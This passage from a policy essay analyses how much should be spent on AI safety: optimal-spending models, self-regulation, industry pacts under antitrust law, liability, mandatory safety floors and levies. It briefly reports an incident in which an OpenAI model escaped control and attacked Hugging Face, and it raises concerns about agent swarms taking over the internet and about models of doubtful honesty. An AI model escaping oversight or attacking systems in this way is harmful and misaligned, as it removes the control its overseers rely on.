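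The full baseline gives a much higher answer. It assumes a 1% risk, half of which money can remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones then finds it optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The result is sensitive to each assumption:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
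| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Larger changes, such as an initial risk of 0.1% or safety spending that is five times less effective, reduce optimal spending to zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but it was zero in the other third. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. Anthropic spends far less than that on safety compute, perhaps $220–660 million a year.

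However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with its own inputs. In slides from August 2025, Jones says spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The spending would cost more than the reduction is worth, and spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost even more. The formula appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption.

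Counting all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten. Optimal spending would then be zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. The simulations would also produce zero much more often. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. On these assumptions, those estimates still support very large spending. A 1% risk doesn't, though a smaller budget could be worthwhile if the first projects were unusually effective.

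Other economists have questioned the inputs. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, reports that Judy Chevalier used spending on asteroid defence to infer a value of life of about $750,000. At that value, even Jones's original formula gives zero spending. But governments may spend too little on asteroid defence, in which case their budgets are a poor guide to how much people value their own lives. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts the comparison with Covid-19, where the deaths and the costs were much clearer. Lashkari also asks whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace.

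*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if the risk is around 1%. This doesn't show that spending 10% would be wise if the money removed only part of the risk.

### Would any of them find the right amount?

The theory explains why a country has more reason than a company to spend on safety. But officials make the country's decisions, and an official personally bears far less than 25% of the loss. Elections may push officials towards the public interest, while lobbying or fear that development will move abroad may push them away from it. An international body has the same difficulty, and its members would also have to agree on how large the risk is.

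Whoever decides also needs to know how dangerous AI is and how well safety work reduces the danger. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't assess the risk may be too strict or too lax. In the worked example, a country that mistook a 10% initial risk for 1% would spend $9 billion and leave a 4% risk. A developer that knew the true figure would spend $7 billion and leave a 5% risk, so the country's mistake would cancel nearly all the advantage of its larger stake.

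## The case for letting developers decide

Supporters of the current arrangement think developers judge the danger best, and a bigger stake in the outcome is of little use to someone who misjudges it. Developers train the models, see the failures first and know which safety projects are going badly. They can also change a budget in days. OpenAI rewrote its monitoring rules within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, probably before a legislature could have drafted a bill.

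A fixed rule can also go out of date. Lawfare complains that many American bills treat AI as a static technology and may define it in ways that don't fit future models. Companies' own rules have already become outdated in this way. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman says the safety frameworks of earlier years dealt mainly with the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that the work will be safe, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A law that copied the older frameworks might well not have covered the model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI's own framework didn't prevent the attack either, but the company's freedom to change its rules helped it correct the mistake quickly afterwards.

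Nobody yet knows which safety methods work best, and developers are trying different ones. Anthropic has brought outside evaluators into the company. OpenAI wants to set safety thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, says the company has committed most of its compute to serving people instead of racing to build self-improving AI. A single rule might force every developer to use one method before anyone knew whether it was the right one. Wang, Huang and colleagues criticise voluntary promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but accept that they let companies pilot different approaches and pursue goals beyond minimising legal risk.

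The industry learns little from these experiments if companies can't see each other's results. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A disclosure law would help companies see what their rivals are doing without prescribing a method, so the value of experimentation is a poor argument for having no rules at all.

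Rules can also burden small firms more than large ones. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, as many American bills do, but not to exempt the largest ones.

### No rules, disclosure or an industry agreement

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference in September 2026 that no new laws are needed, as Stanciuc reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). He also told CBS that America should go as fast as it can but that companies should never ship unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His tone has hardened since August, when he advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control; he later claimed that there is no risk of AI ending the world by 2030 (Dina,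 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

The Trump administration also puts speed first. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*). His September accord leaves companies to police themselves.

Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown but supports independent evaluators. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and argues that an extreme concentration of power is itself dangerous. Having several developers protects the public against one bad decision-maker, but it is less reassuring if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%.

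Dean Ball, a policy writer, would require disclosure and little else. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, covers developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. Each would have to publish a safety framework that includes the conditions for stopping training or deployment, but the company would choose the thresholds. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties for violations. For three years, states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including disclosure. Companies would have to add up their research spending to find out whether the law applied, but they would not have to report how much went to safety.

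Altman and Amodei want developers to agree on common standards, and both now want more than voluntary action by individual companies. In mid-September, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that shared standards are needed to avoid putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage". OpenAI said its own September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

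The November essay is closer to Altman's older position than to his September one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capabilities and, eventually, an international authority with inspection powers.

Amodei proposed an industry agreement in September, and by November he was outlining legislation with mandatory testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He hasn't given up on voluntary action, though. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

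### Customers, staff and the courts

Zuckerberg (2026) argues that developers already have strong reasons to be careful, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability". His example is Muse, a model Meta held back for several months to work on safety and security. Mathur (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta did not ask its rivals to wait too.

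A developer whose agent deletes the wrong files will lose business. But a customer who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a model that obeys, and other customers may never learn that their developer's model refuses such requests less reliably than rival models do. Customers therefore give developers a much stronger reason to make models obedient than to protect third parties.

Staff are harder to replace than customers, and many of them are worried. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition by the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. But the petition urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. If even chief scientists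 and a chief executive think they need a government's help to slow down, pressure from staff is probably not enough.

Liability is the most developed alternative to regulation. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes can decide for itself how much to spend on preventing it. An insurer that shares the cost has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more if it is careless. Ball's draft argues for liability over licensing because a duty of reasonable care can adapt as the technology changes. Disclosure could strengthen liability, since an injured person could show a court that a company had ignored its own published threshold.

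The Hugging Face incident exposes a weakness in this approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the economic damage as minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents could soon take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under ordinary liability, companies pay for the damage they cause, so OpenAI would have owed very little for the accident that most alarmed the industry. After a real catastrophe, it could pay no more than it had. An article in Common Dreams argues that the law limits shareholders' losses on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will cover the harm a company does to others, and that none of the usual ways of compensating victims works for a catastrophe.

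Courts could respond by charging extra for near misses. If an accident did little damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion loss, the extra charge would be $500 million, which a large developer could pay. This would preserve much of the incentive to be careful without waiting for a catastrophe. But courts would need new powers to award such sums, and they would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover, but not with effectively unlimited ones.

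### Can a careful company raise its rivals' standards?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company publishes a safety technique that others can adopt, or becomes known for a responsible practice that attracts good recruits. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

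The main evidence that developers follow each other's example is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025. But governments were also pressing companies to act. Britain asked companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and Meta and xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. Anthropic's example therefore explains OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks better than Meta's and xAI's, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also under some government pressure.

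If companies were copying more than the form of each other's safety frameworks, the expensive parts should have spread too. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 promises to the White House. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored highest, as one would expect if they influenced each other, but their size and early signing could also explain this. Meta, one of the six, scored zero for protecting model weights, as did ten companies outside the forum. The scores also rely on what companies publish, so a company could score well without having good practices. Several companies later weakened their promises to pause, which is another reason to doubt that frameworks changed spending much.

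Embedded evaluators are better evidence that one developer can influence another. Anthropic promised them employee-like access on 12 September 2026, Altman backed the idea, and by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators. The practice is intrusive, yet it spread in about two months. However, OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised, and it had other reasons to invite them because it had lost control of its own models and the White House accord had encouraged similar steps. Anthropic's example probably made some difference, but there is no good evidence that it has increased a rival's safety budget.

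Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. thezvi also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff. A rival that adopted the practice because of this misunderstanding could still improve safety, but might drop it after discovering the mistake.

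### An industry pact and competition law

An agreement could assure each company that its rivals are slowing down too, which a good example can't do. In Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and embedded evaluators would check that they complied. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, suggests how this could work. For example, a developer whose model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would have to obtain specified safety certifications before continuing. Companies could also agree to limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

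The evaluators matter because outsiders can't see much of this. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators with access to the company's systems could tell the difference. But they can't do anything about a company that refuses to join a pact, and that company would gain from the others' restraint. In the two-company game, a company has to lose more than it gains by being careless, so the pact would also need a way to punish companies that break it.

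American competition law may forbid such a pact. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pact to slow AI development as a naked restriction on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

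The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers would make much the same claim, although the danger they describe is far greater.

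The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Joint safety research is much less risky if each company still sets its own timetable, and existing law gives research ventures some protection. A company can also admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone. Altman is therefore right that companies can start without an exemption, but the parts of the plan that would directly limit everyone's pace are the hardest to do legally.

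Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver from competition law. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic wants governments to impose on its competitors a burden it has chosen for itself. A government could reduce this danger by approving only specific limits for a fixed period and keeping prices and customers out of the talks. The government would then be helping to set the pace, so a pact strong enough to slow every developer would no longer leave the decision entirely to them.

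### Conflicts of interest and investors

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares while Amodei, its chief executive, proposed how to run it. Amodei can reply that his company accepted costs before its rivals had to, and that outsiders can check a developer's decisions more easily than they can acquire its knowledge.

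That reply depends on independent evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason to please it. METR, another evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article points to personal and financial links between one of METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to the government. Evaluators would be closer to that model if a public body or a pooled industry fund chose and paid them.

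Investors could make it harder for a company to slow down, even if its leaders wanted to. Anthropic can't cancel most of its computing contracts, so it would still have to pay for its chips during a pause. The Common Dreams article also warns that once pension and index funds own the shares, millions of households will have a financial interest in opposing a slowdown.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors a legal defence if they spend more on safety than would maximise profits, but it doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so the people most likely to be harmed by a disaster can't sue on those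 grounds unless they own shares.

Founder control gives a company's leader more freedom from investors. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders could not have forced him to release Muse earlier. They also could not force him to delay a model he wrongly thought was safe.

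## The case for governments setting a minimum share for safety

Under a spending floor, founders and investors could choose to spend more on safety than the law required, but not less. The best-known figure for such a minimum comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023).

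### Where the one third comes from

Bengio and colleagues justified the figure by saying that the stakes are high and that safety funding ought to be "comparable to" funding for AI capabilities, but they offered no calculation. *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024, announced in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The revision keeps the fraction and the comparison with capabilities, and adds that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. That estimate is a sign of neglect, but it would support a minimum of 10% or 50% equally well.

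The comparison with capabilities is also imprecise. A company that spent a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities. Spending on the two would be equal only if the remaining third went to something else.

Some of the gap between Bengio and colleagues' one-third and the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported exists because the one-third covers more. It is a share of the whole research budget, including salaries, and their list of research problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect.

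"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", the best-known source for a minimum share, calls on companies and public funders to voluntarily spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. It asks governments for safety standards, legal liability and, for exceptionally capable systems, licensing, but not for a compulsory minimum. The one-third figure is probably best understood as a claim that safety should be one of the field's main activities, so a legislator would need some other basis for choosing a number.

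### Senator Becker's bill

In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act. The bill would require major AI developers to dedicate a minimum percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. Becker compared AI to an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would want to board. The comparison supports acting on the risk, but not a minimum percentage in particular.

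KALW reported no figure for the percentage and no definition of a major developer or of safety research. "A percentage of their research" could mean money, compute or staff, and a company might meet the minimum on one measure and miss it on another. KALW's headline described a bill still to come, while the article said Becker had already introduced it. The headline is almost certainly right, because California's legislature finished its regular work for 2026 at the end of August and its next session opens on 7 December. The Act was probably still only an announcement in early December.

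Congress could also override a minimum set by California. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A rule on how a developer divides its research looks like the kind of law that draft would block. Anthropic has circulated a narrower federal bill that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Depending on its wording, that bill could let California keep a required percentage but prevent the state from making companies report their figures or allow outside checks.

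### Why a fixed share might work

In the two-company game described earlier, each company was careless because being careful put it at a disadvantage if the other wasn't. A 20% floor would prevent any competitor covered by the law from gaining an advantage by spending 5%, though foreign rivals could still spend less. Companies also wouldn't need to agree on a minimum among themselves, so they would avoid the risk of breaching competition law that comes with an industry pact.

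A percentage also keeps pace with a fast-growing industry. A fixed requirement of $500 million a year could be demanding when the law passed and trivial three years later, whereas under a 20% floor, a company that doubles its research spending also has to double its minimum safety spending. The floor is in effect a 25-cent surcharge on every dollar of other research, which will appeal to people who want AI development to slow down but look like a tax to those who don't.

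A minimum share has the advantage of being simple. A board member, a journalist or a voter can understand "at least 20%" and ask whether the company met it, which is harder with a technical standard for biological risk. Gan finds that a developer should ideally put more compute into safety early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. But in Gan's simulations, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly less efficient, provided that safety work does not also make models more capable. The main difficulty with a minimum share is that safety work may not meet that condition.

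The last and slowest advantage is that a legal minimum would make demand for safety researchers much more dependable. A student choosing a doctoral topic today has to guess whether AI companies will still want safety researchers in five years. With a minimum in place, universities could also plan courses and posts around that demand.

A minimum share for safety doesn't determine which other activity shrinks. A developer can take the compute from its customers, from capabilities research or from new chips. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. Moving 5 percentage points of a developer's compute from capabilities to safety therefore slows capabilities research by about 5% if it had half the compute, but by only about 3.5% if it had 73%. Gan notes that one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 put at least 73% of its compute spending outside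 paying customers. On that figure, cutting capabilities research reduces risk with less loss of service to customers, but a company in a race might well prefer to cut anything else.

For that reason, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* pairs the minimum share for safety with a minimum share for outside customers. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

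### Measuring the total is easier than measuring the safety part

A minimum share is a fraction of the research budget, so a regulator has to measure both the budget and the part that goes to safety. Several bills already use the research budget to decide which companies to cover. Dean Ball's $1 billion threshold is one example. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework covers a developer of very large models once its annual AI revenue passes $500 million or its annual AI research spending passes $1 billion. Congressman Scott Franklin said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments".

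But these definitions only determine whether a company's spending exceeds a threshold. A company that spends $10 billion a year is above a $1 billion threshold however its accountants classify the doubtful items. Under a floor, each doubtful item would change how much the company must spend on safety. If the company reclassified $2 billion of research as product engineering, the bills above would still cover it, but a 20% floor would require it to spend $400 million less on safety.

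Legislators would also have to decide which research counts toward the total. Google DeepMind works on weather forecasting and protein structures as well as frontier models. If the minimum share applied to all AI research, the company would have to spend more on safety because of that other work too, although nobody expects a weather model to escape human control. If the law counted only frontier research, the company would have a reason to classify its frontier projects as something else.

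The safety part is harder still because so much research serves both safety and capabilities. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks a regulator would find them very difficult to separate because the company knows far more about each project than any official does.

### Five ways to meet a 20% floor

Suppose a company spends $0.6 billion of its $10 billion research budget on safety. A 20% floor would require $2 billion, which is $1.4 billion more. The table shows the company's current position and four simple ways to comply, in billions of dollars.

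| | Reported research budget | Reported safety spending | Actual safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Move money from other research | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Add new money for safety | 11.75 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Rename other research as safety | 10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Shift other research outside the definition | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Moving $1.4 billion from the company's other research to safety cuts that other research by 15%. Adding new money instead costs $1.75 billion, because the extra spending also increases the budget on which the 20% is calculated.

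Relabeling research as safety work is easy and need not involve a lie, because some research also serves other purposes. A tool that shows what happens inside a model can reveal deception and also help engineers fix a training run. A test of how well a model does AI research is both a safety evaluation and a measure of progress. The company could reach the minimum by finding a plausible safety benefit in 15% of its other research. When Anthropic calculated its 6%, it counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally, but it had no legal minimum to meet at the time.

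Moving research outside the definition is a much less effective way to evade the requirement by itself, because the company would have to move $7 billion. Each billion removed from the total lowers the requirement by only $0.2 billion, whereas each billion relabelled as safety spending closes the gap by a full billion.

The fifth and most likely way is a mixture. The company could shift $2 billion of research into product engineering, which lowers the requirement to $1.6 billion, then relabel $0.5 billion of other research as safety and move another $0.5 billion into actual safety work. It would report spending exactly 20% on safety. Actual safety spending would rise from $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, a little over a third of the increase the law seemed to require.

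### What companies did when research earned a tax cut

China has tried something similar with research spending. Its InnoCom programme cut the corporate income tax rate to 15% for companies that met several conditions, including spending a minimum share of sales on research. The standard rate has been 25% since 2008. The minimum share was 3, 4 or 6%, depending on the company's size. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded.

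Many companies reported research spending just above the minimum. Their other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the same point, as one would expect if they had relabelled some office costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. The programme also produced a real increase in research, which made the companies more productive.

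If 24.2% of the $2 billion in the example were relabelled, about $1.5 billion would be genuine safety spending, two and a half times what the company spent before. On that evidence, a floor could still work despite a good deal of cheating. Chen and colleagues find that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common, because a credit rewards every relabelled dollar.

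But the Chinese figure is probably too optimistic for AI safety. An auditor who visits a factory has some chance of telling a laboratory from an office. Safety and capabilities research are harder to tell apart because they use the same chips and often the same code, and the same person may do both. The Chinese companies could also decline the tax cut if reaching the minimum was too expensive. A company can't opt out of a compulsory minimum, so it has a stronger reason to relabel other work as safety research.

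Measuring results instead of effort doesn't solve the problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, measure safety. They combined each language model's scores on ordinary ability tests into one general score, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore improve its "safety" scores by training a bigger model. If a law counted any work that raised such scores as safety work, much capabilities research would qualify.

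Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more able. A narrow legal definition could likewise count only work on problems that general progress leaves unsolved. This would be harder to abuse, but it would exclude some useful research, because a method can make a model both safer and more capable. Companies would also have a reason to favour whatever the definition covered. OpenAI's expanded monitoring was an expensive and probably valuable response to the Hugging Face incident, but it would not count under a definition limited to research.

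### Making companies publish the work

The most promising way to deal with companies relabelling capabilities research as safety research hardly depends on how safety research is defined. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the results of everything they run on the compute they count towards the minimum, along with nearly all of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding what the work was for.

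The floor would start at about 5% of compute, low enough for the government to accept the result even if companies effectively used all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold code that revealed the design of their models, and researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further omissions case by case. If the arrangement produced safety research without too much progress in capabilities, the floor would rise to about 25%. A company could also meet its obligation by donating compute to non-profit safety organisations.

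Publication matters most at the beginning, when an audit would be least useful. Larsen and Dean expect even a robust audit to have a 6% error. If that is a share of total compute, an auditor couldn't reliably distinguish a company that met a 5% floor from one that did no safety research, although the difference between 6% and 25% would be clear.

Publication has drawbacks, some of which AI Futures Project acknowledges. Companies may keep their best code and methods out of published experiments, so the research could be done on systems unlike the ones that matter. Some findings are also dangerous to release, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, and foreign competitors could read everything published. Exceptions to publication would have to be fairly broad, and companies could use each one to hide ordinary research.

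Even honest safety work can speed up the development of capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that safety research using 25% of compute would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. In its example, only 5% of compute remains for capabilities, so this side effect would double the effective amount. As an alternative to publication, it suggests that auditors estimate how much each company's capabilities gain from safety research and that the government adjust the minimum share accordingly. Publication was meant to spare auditors a difficult judgement, and this estimate would be harder still.

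### Is there enough good work to fund?

Money cannot immediately create experienced researchers. If one safety researcher costs $2 million a year in pay and compute, the missing $1.4 billion would pay for 700 more at a single company. The search that Mint commissioned found 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers combined. Even if the true number is three times as high, four companies with the same shortfall would have to hire 2,800 people from a field where they already employ about 1,100.

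In the short run, companies required to spend a minimum share on safety would mostly hire researchers from each other and from everyone else, and pay would rise. Similarly, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay because the supply of scientists responds slowly. Estimates of the policy's benefits that ignored this effect could be 30 to 50% too high. For AI safety, universities, public institutes and independent evaluators would be among those losing staff, so a minimum share could weaken the organisations that are supposed to check whether companies comply with it.

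Growing research budgets make this worse. If the company's budget doubled each year and the floor took full effect after two years, it would need to spend $8 billion on safety, 13 times what it spends now. A government could phase the floor in more slowly, but then most of the money would arrive after the years that people like Amodei consider the most dangerous.

Some of the money can be spent on compute. AI Futures Project points out that certain kinds of safety research need a lot of compute, either for experiments or to monitor models while they run. AI agents can also do some of the research, and Anthropic says Claude now leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. The shortage of people is therefore less of a constraint than it was when Bengio and colleagues proposed a minimum share of one third. It still matters, because people have to choose the questions and decide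 which answers to trust, especially when the researcher is a model whose honesty is in doubt.

Some supporters might tolerate waste, because money a company wastes on safety is at least not spent on making its models more powerful. But if the main aim is to slow development, a cap on capabilities research does so more directly.

### Letting the government choose the research

A levy would let the government choose which research to fund, but it has been discussed in less detail than a floor. Gan notes that Jones ends a paper on how much society should spend by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should pay for safety research. AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible tools but does not recommend any. Britain already charges gambling companies a levy that pays for research and treatment.

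A levy would remove the hardest part of the measurement problem, which is deciding which projects count as safety. The government would need to know only a company's total research spending or how many chips it used. A company couldn't lower its levy by renaming projects as safety work, though it could still try to shrink the total.

Public funders could also support work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as research that shows a popular product is unsafe or mainly helps a competitor. They could also pay the independent evaluators, which would ease the conflict of interest described earlier. The sums need not be large by the industry's standards. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. If Anthropic spends $14.6 billion a year on computing, a 1% levy on that spending would raise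 $146 million from one company.

The disadvantage of a levy is that much of the most useful research requires access to unreleased systems and to the people who built them, and a grant provides neither. Civil servants may also fund what they understand best. A levy might even reduce the work that only developers can do. If the company in the example paid a levy of $1.4 billion and then halved its own $0.6 billion safety budget because it had already contributed, total safety spending would be $1.7 billion instead of $2 billion, and the $0.3 billion cut would fall on its internal testing and monitoring. A levy therefore works better alongside some duty on the company than as a replacement for one.

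The government could also pay for results without choosing the researchers. The *Science* version of the one-third proposal suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy something that meets a stated description. For example, it could promise $500 million for a method that reliably detects deception in models its inventors have never seen. Taxpayers would owe nothing if everyone failed. But somebody would have to write a test that a useless method could not pass, and for many of the dangers nobody yet knows how.

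### Reporting before any floor

The reporting and verification parts of Becker's bill would be useful even without a minimum percentage. Companies could publish audited figures under a common definition for two or three years before a legislature decided whether to set a minimum. The auditors may exist by then, since Illinois has passed the country's first law requiring third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Those auditors will examine safety practices, not budgets, but they will be familiar with the companies.

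Companies' expectations about a future law could skew what they report during a trial period. If they expected the same minimum share for everyone, they would have a reason to report a high safety share and argue that no law was necessary. If they expected the law to require an increase over their own past spending, they would want to report a low share. A legislature could reduce the second problem by promising early that any minimum would apply equally to all companies.

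The trial would also directly test whether a floor could work. Several auditors could independently classify the same sample of projects. In the $10 billion company, the gap between present spending and the floor is 14% of the budget. If auditors disagreed about projects worth more than that, the company could pass or fail depending on which auditor it got, and the legislature would do better to choose a levy or a safety standard.

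## The case for governments setting safety standards and leaving budgets to companies

Supporters of safety standards want the government to decide how safe a model has to be and let the company work out what that costs. In the worked example above, a developer left to itself spent $7 billion and accepted a 5% chance of disaster. If the law capped that chance at 0.4%, the developer would have to spend $32 billion, the same amount a large country would choose. If it then found safety methods that worked twice as well, it could halve its spending and still meet the cap. If the law instead required it to spend at least $32 billion, the better methods would reduce the risk to the public.

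Nobody can measure a 0.4% chance of disaster, so actual laws regulate things that officials can check. The weakest laws require developers to publish their safety practices. Stronger ones bring in outside evaluators, require developers to show that their risks are acceptable, or let the government halt a model.

### Disclosure

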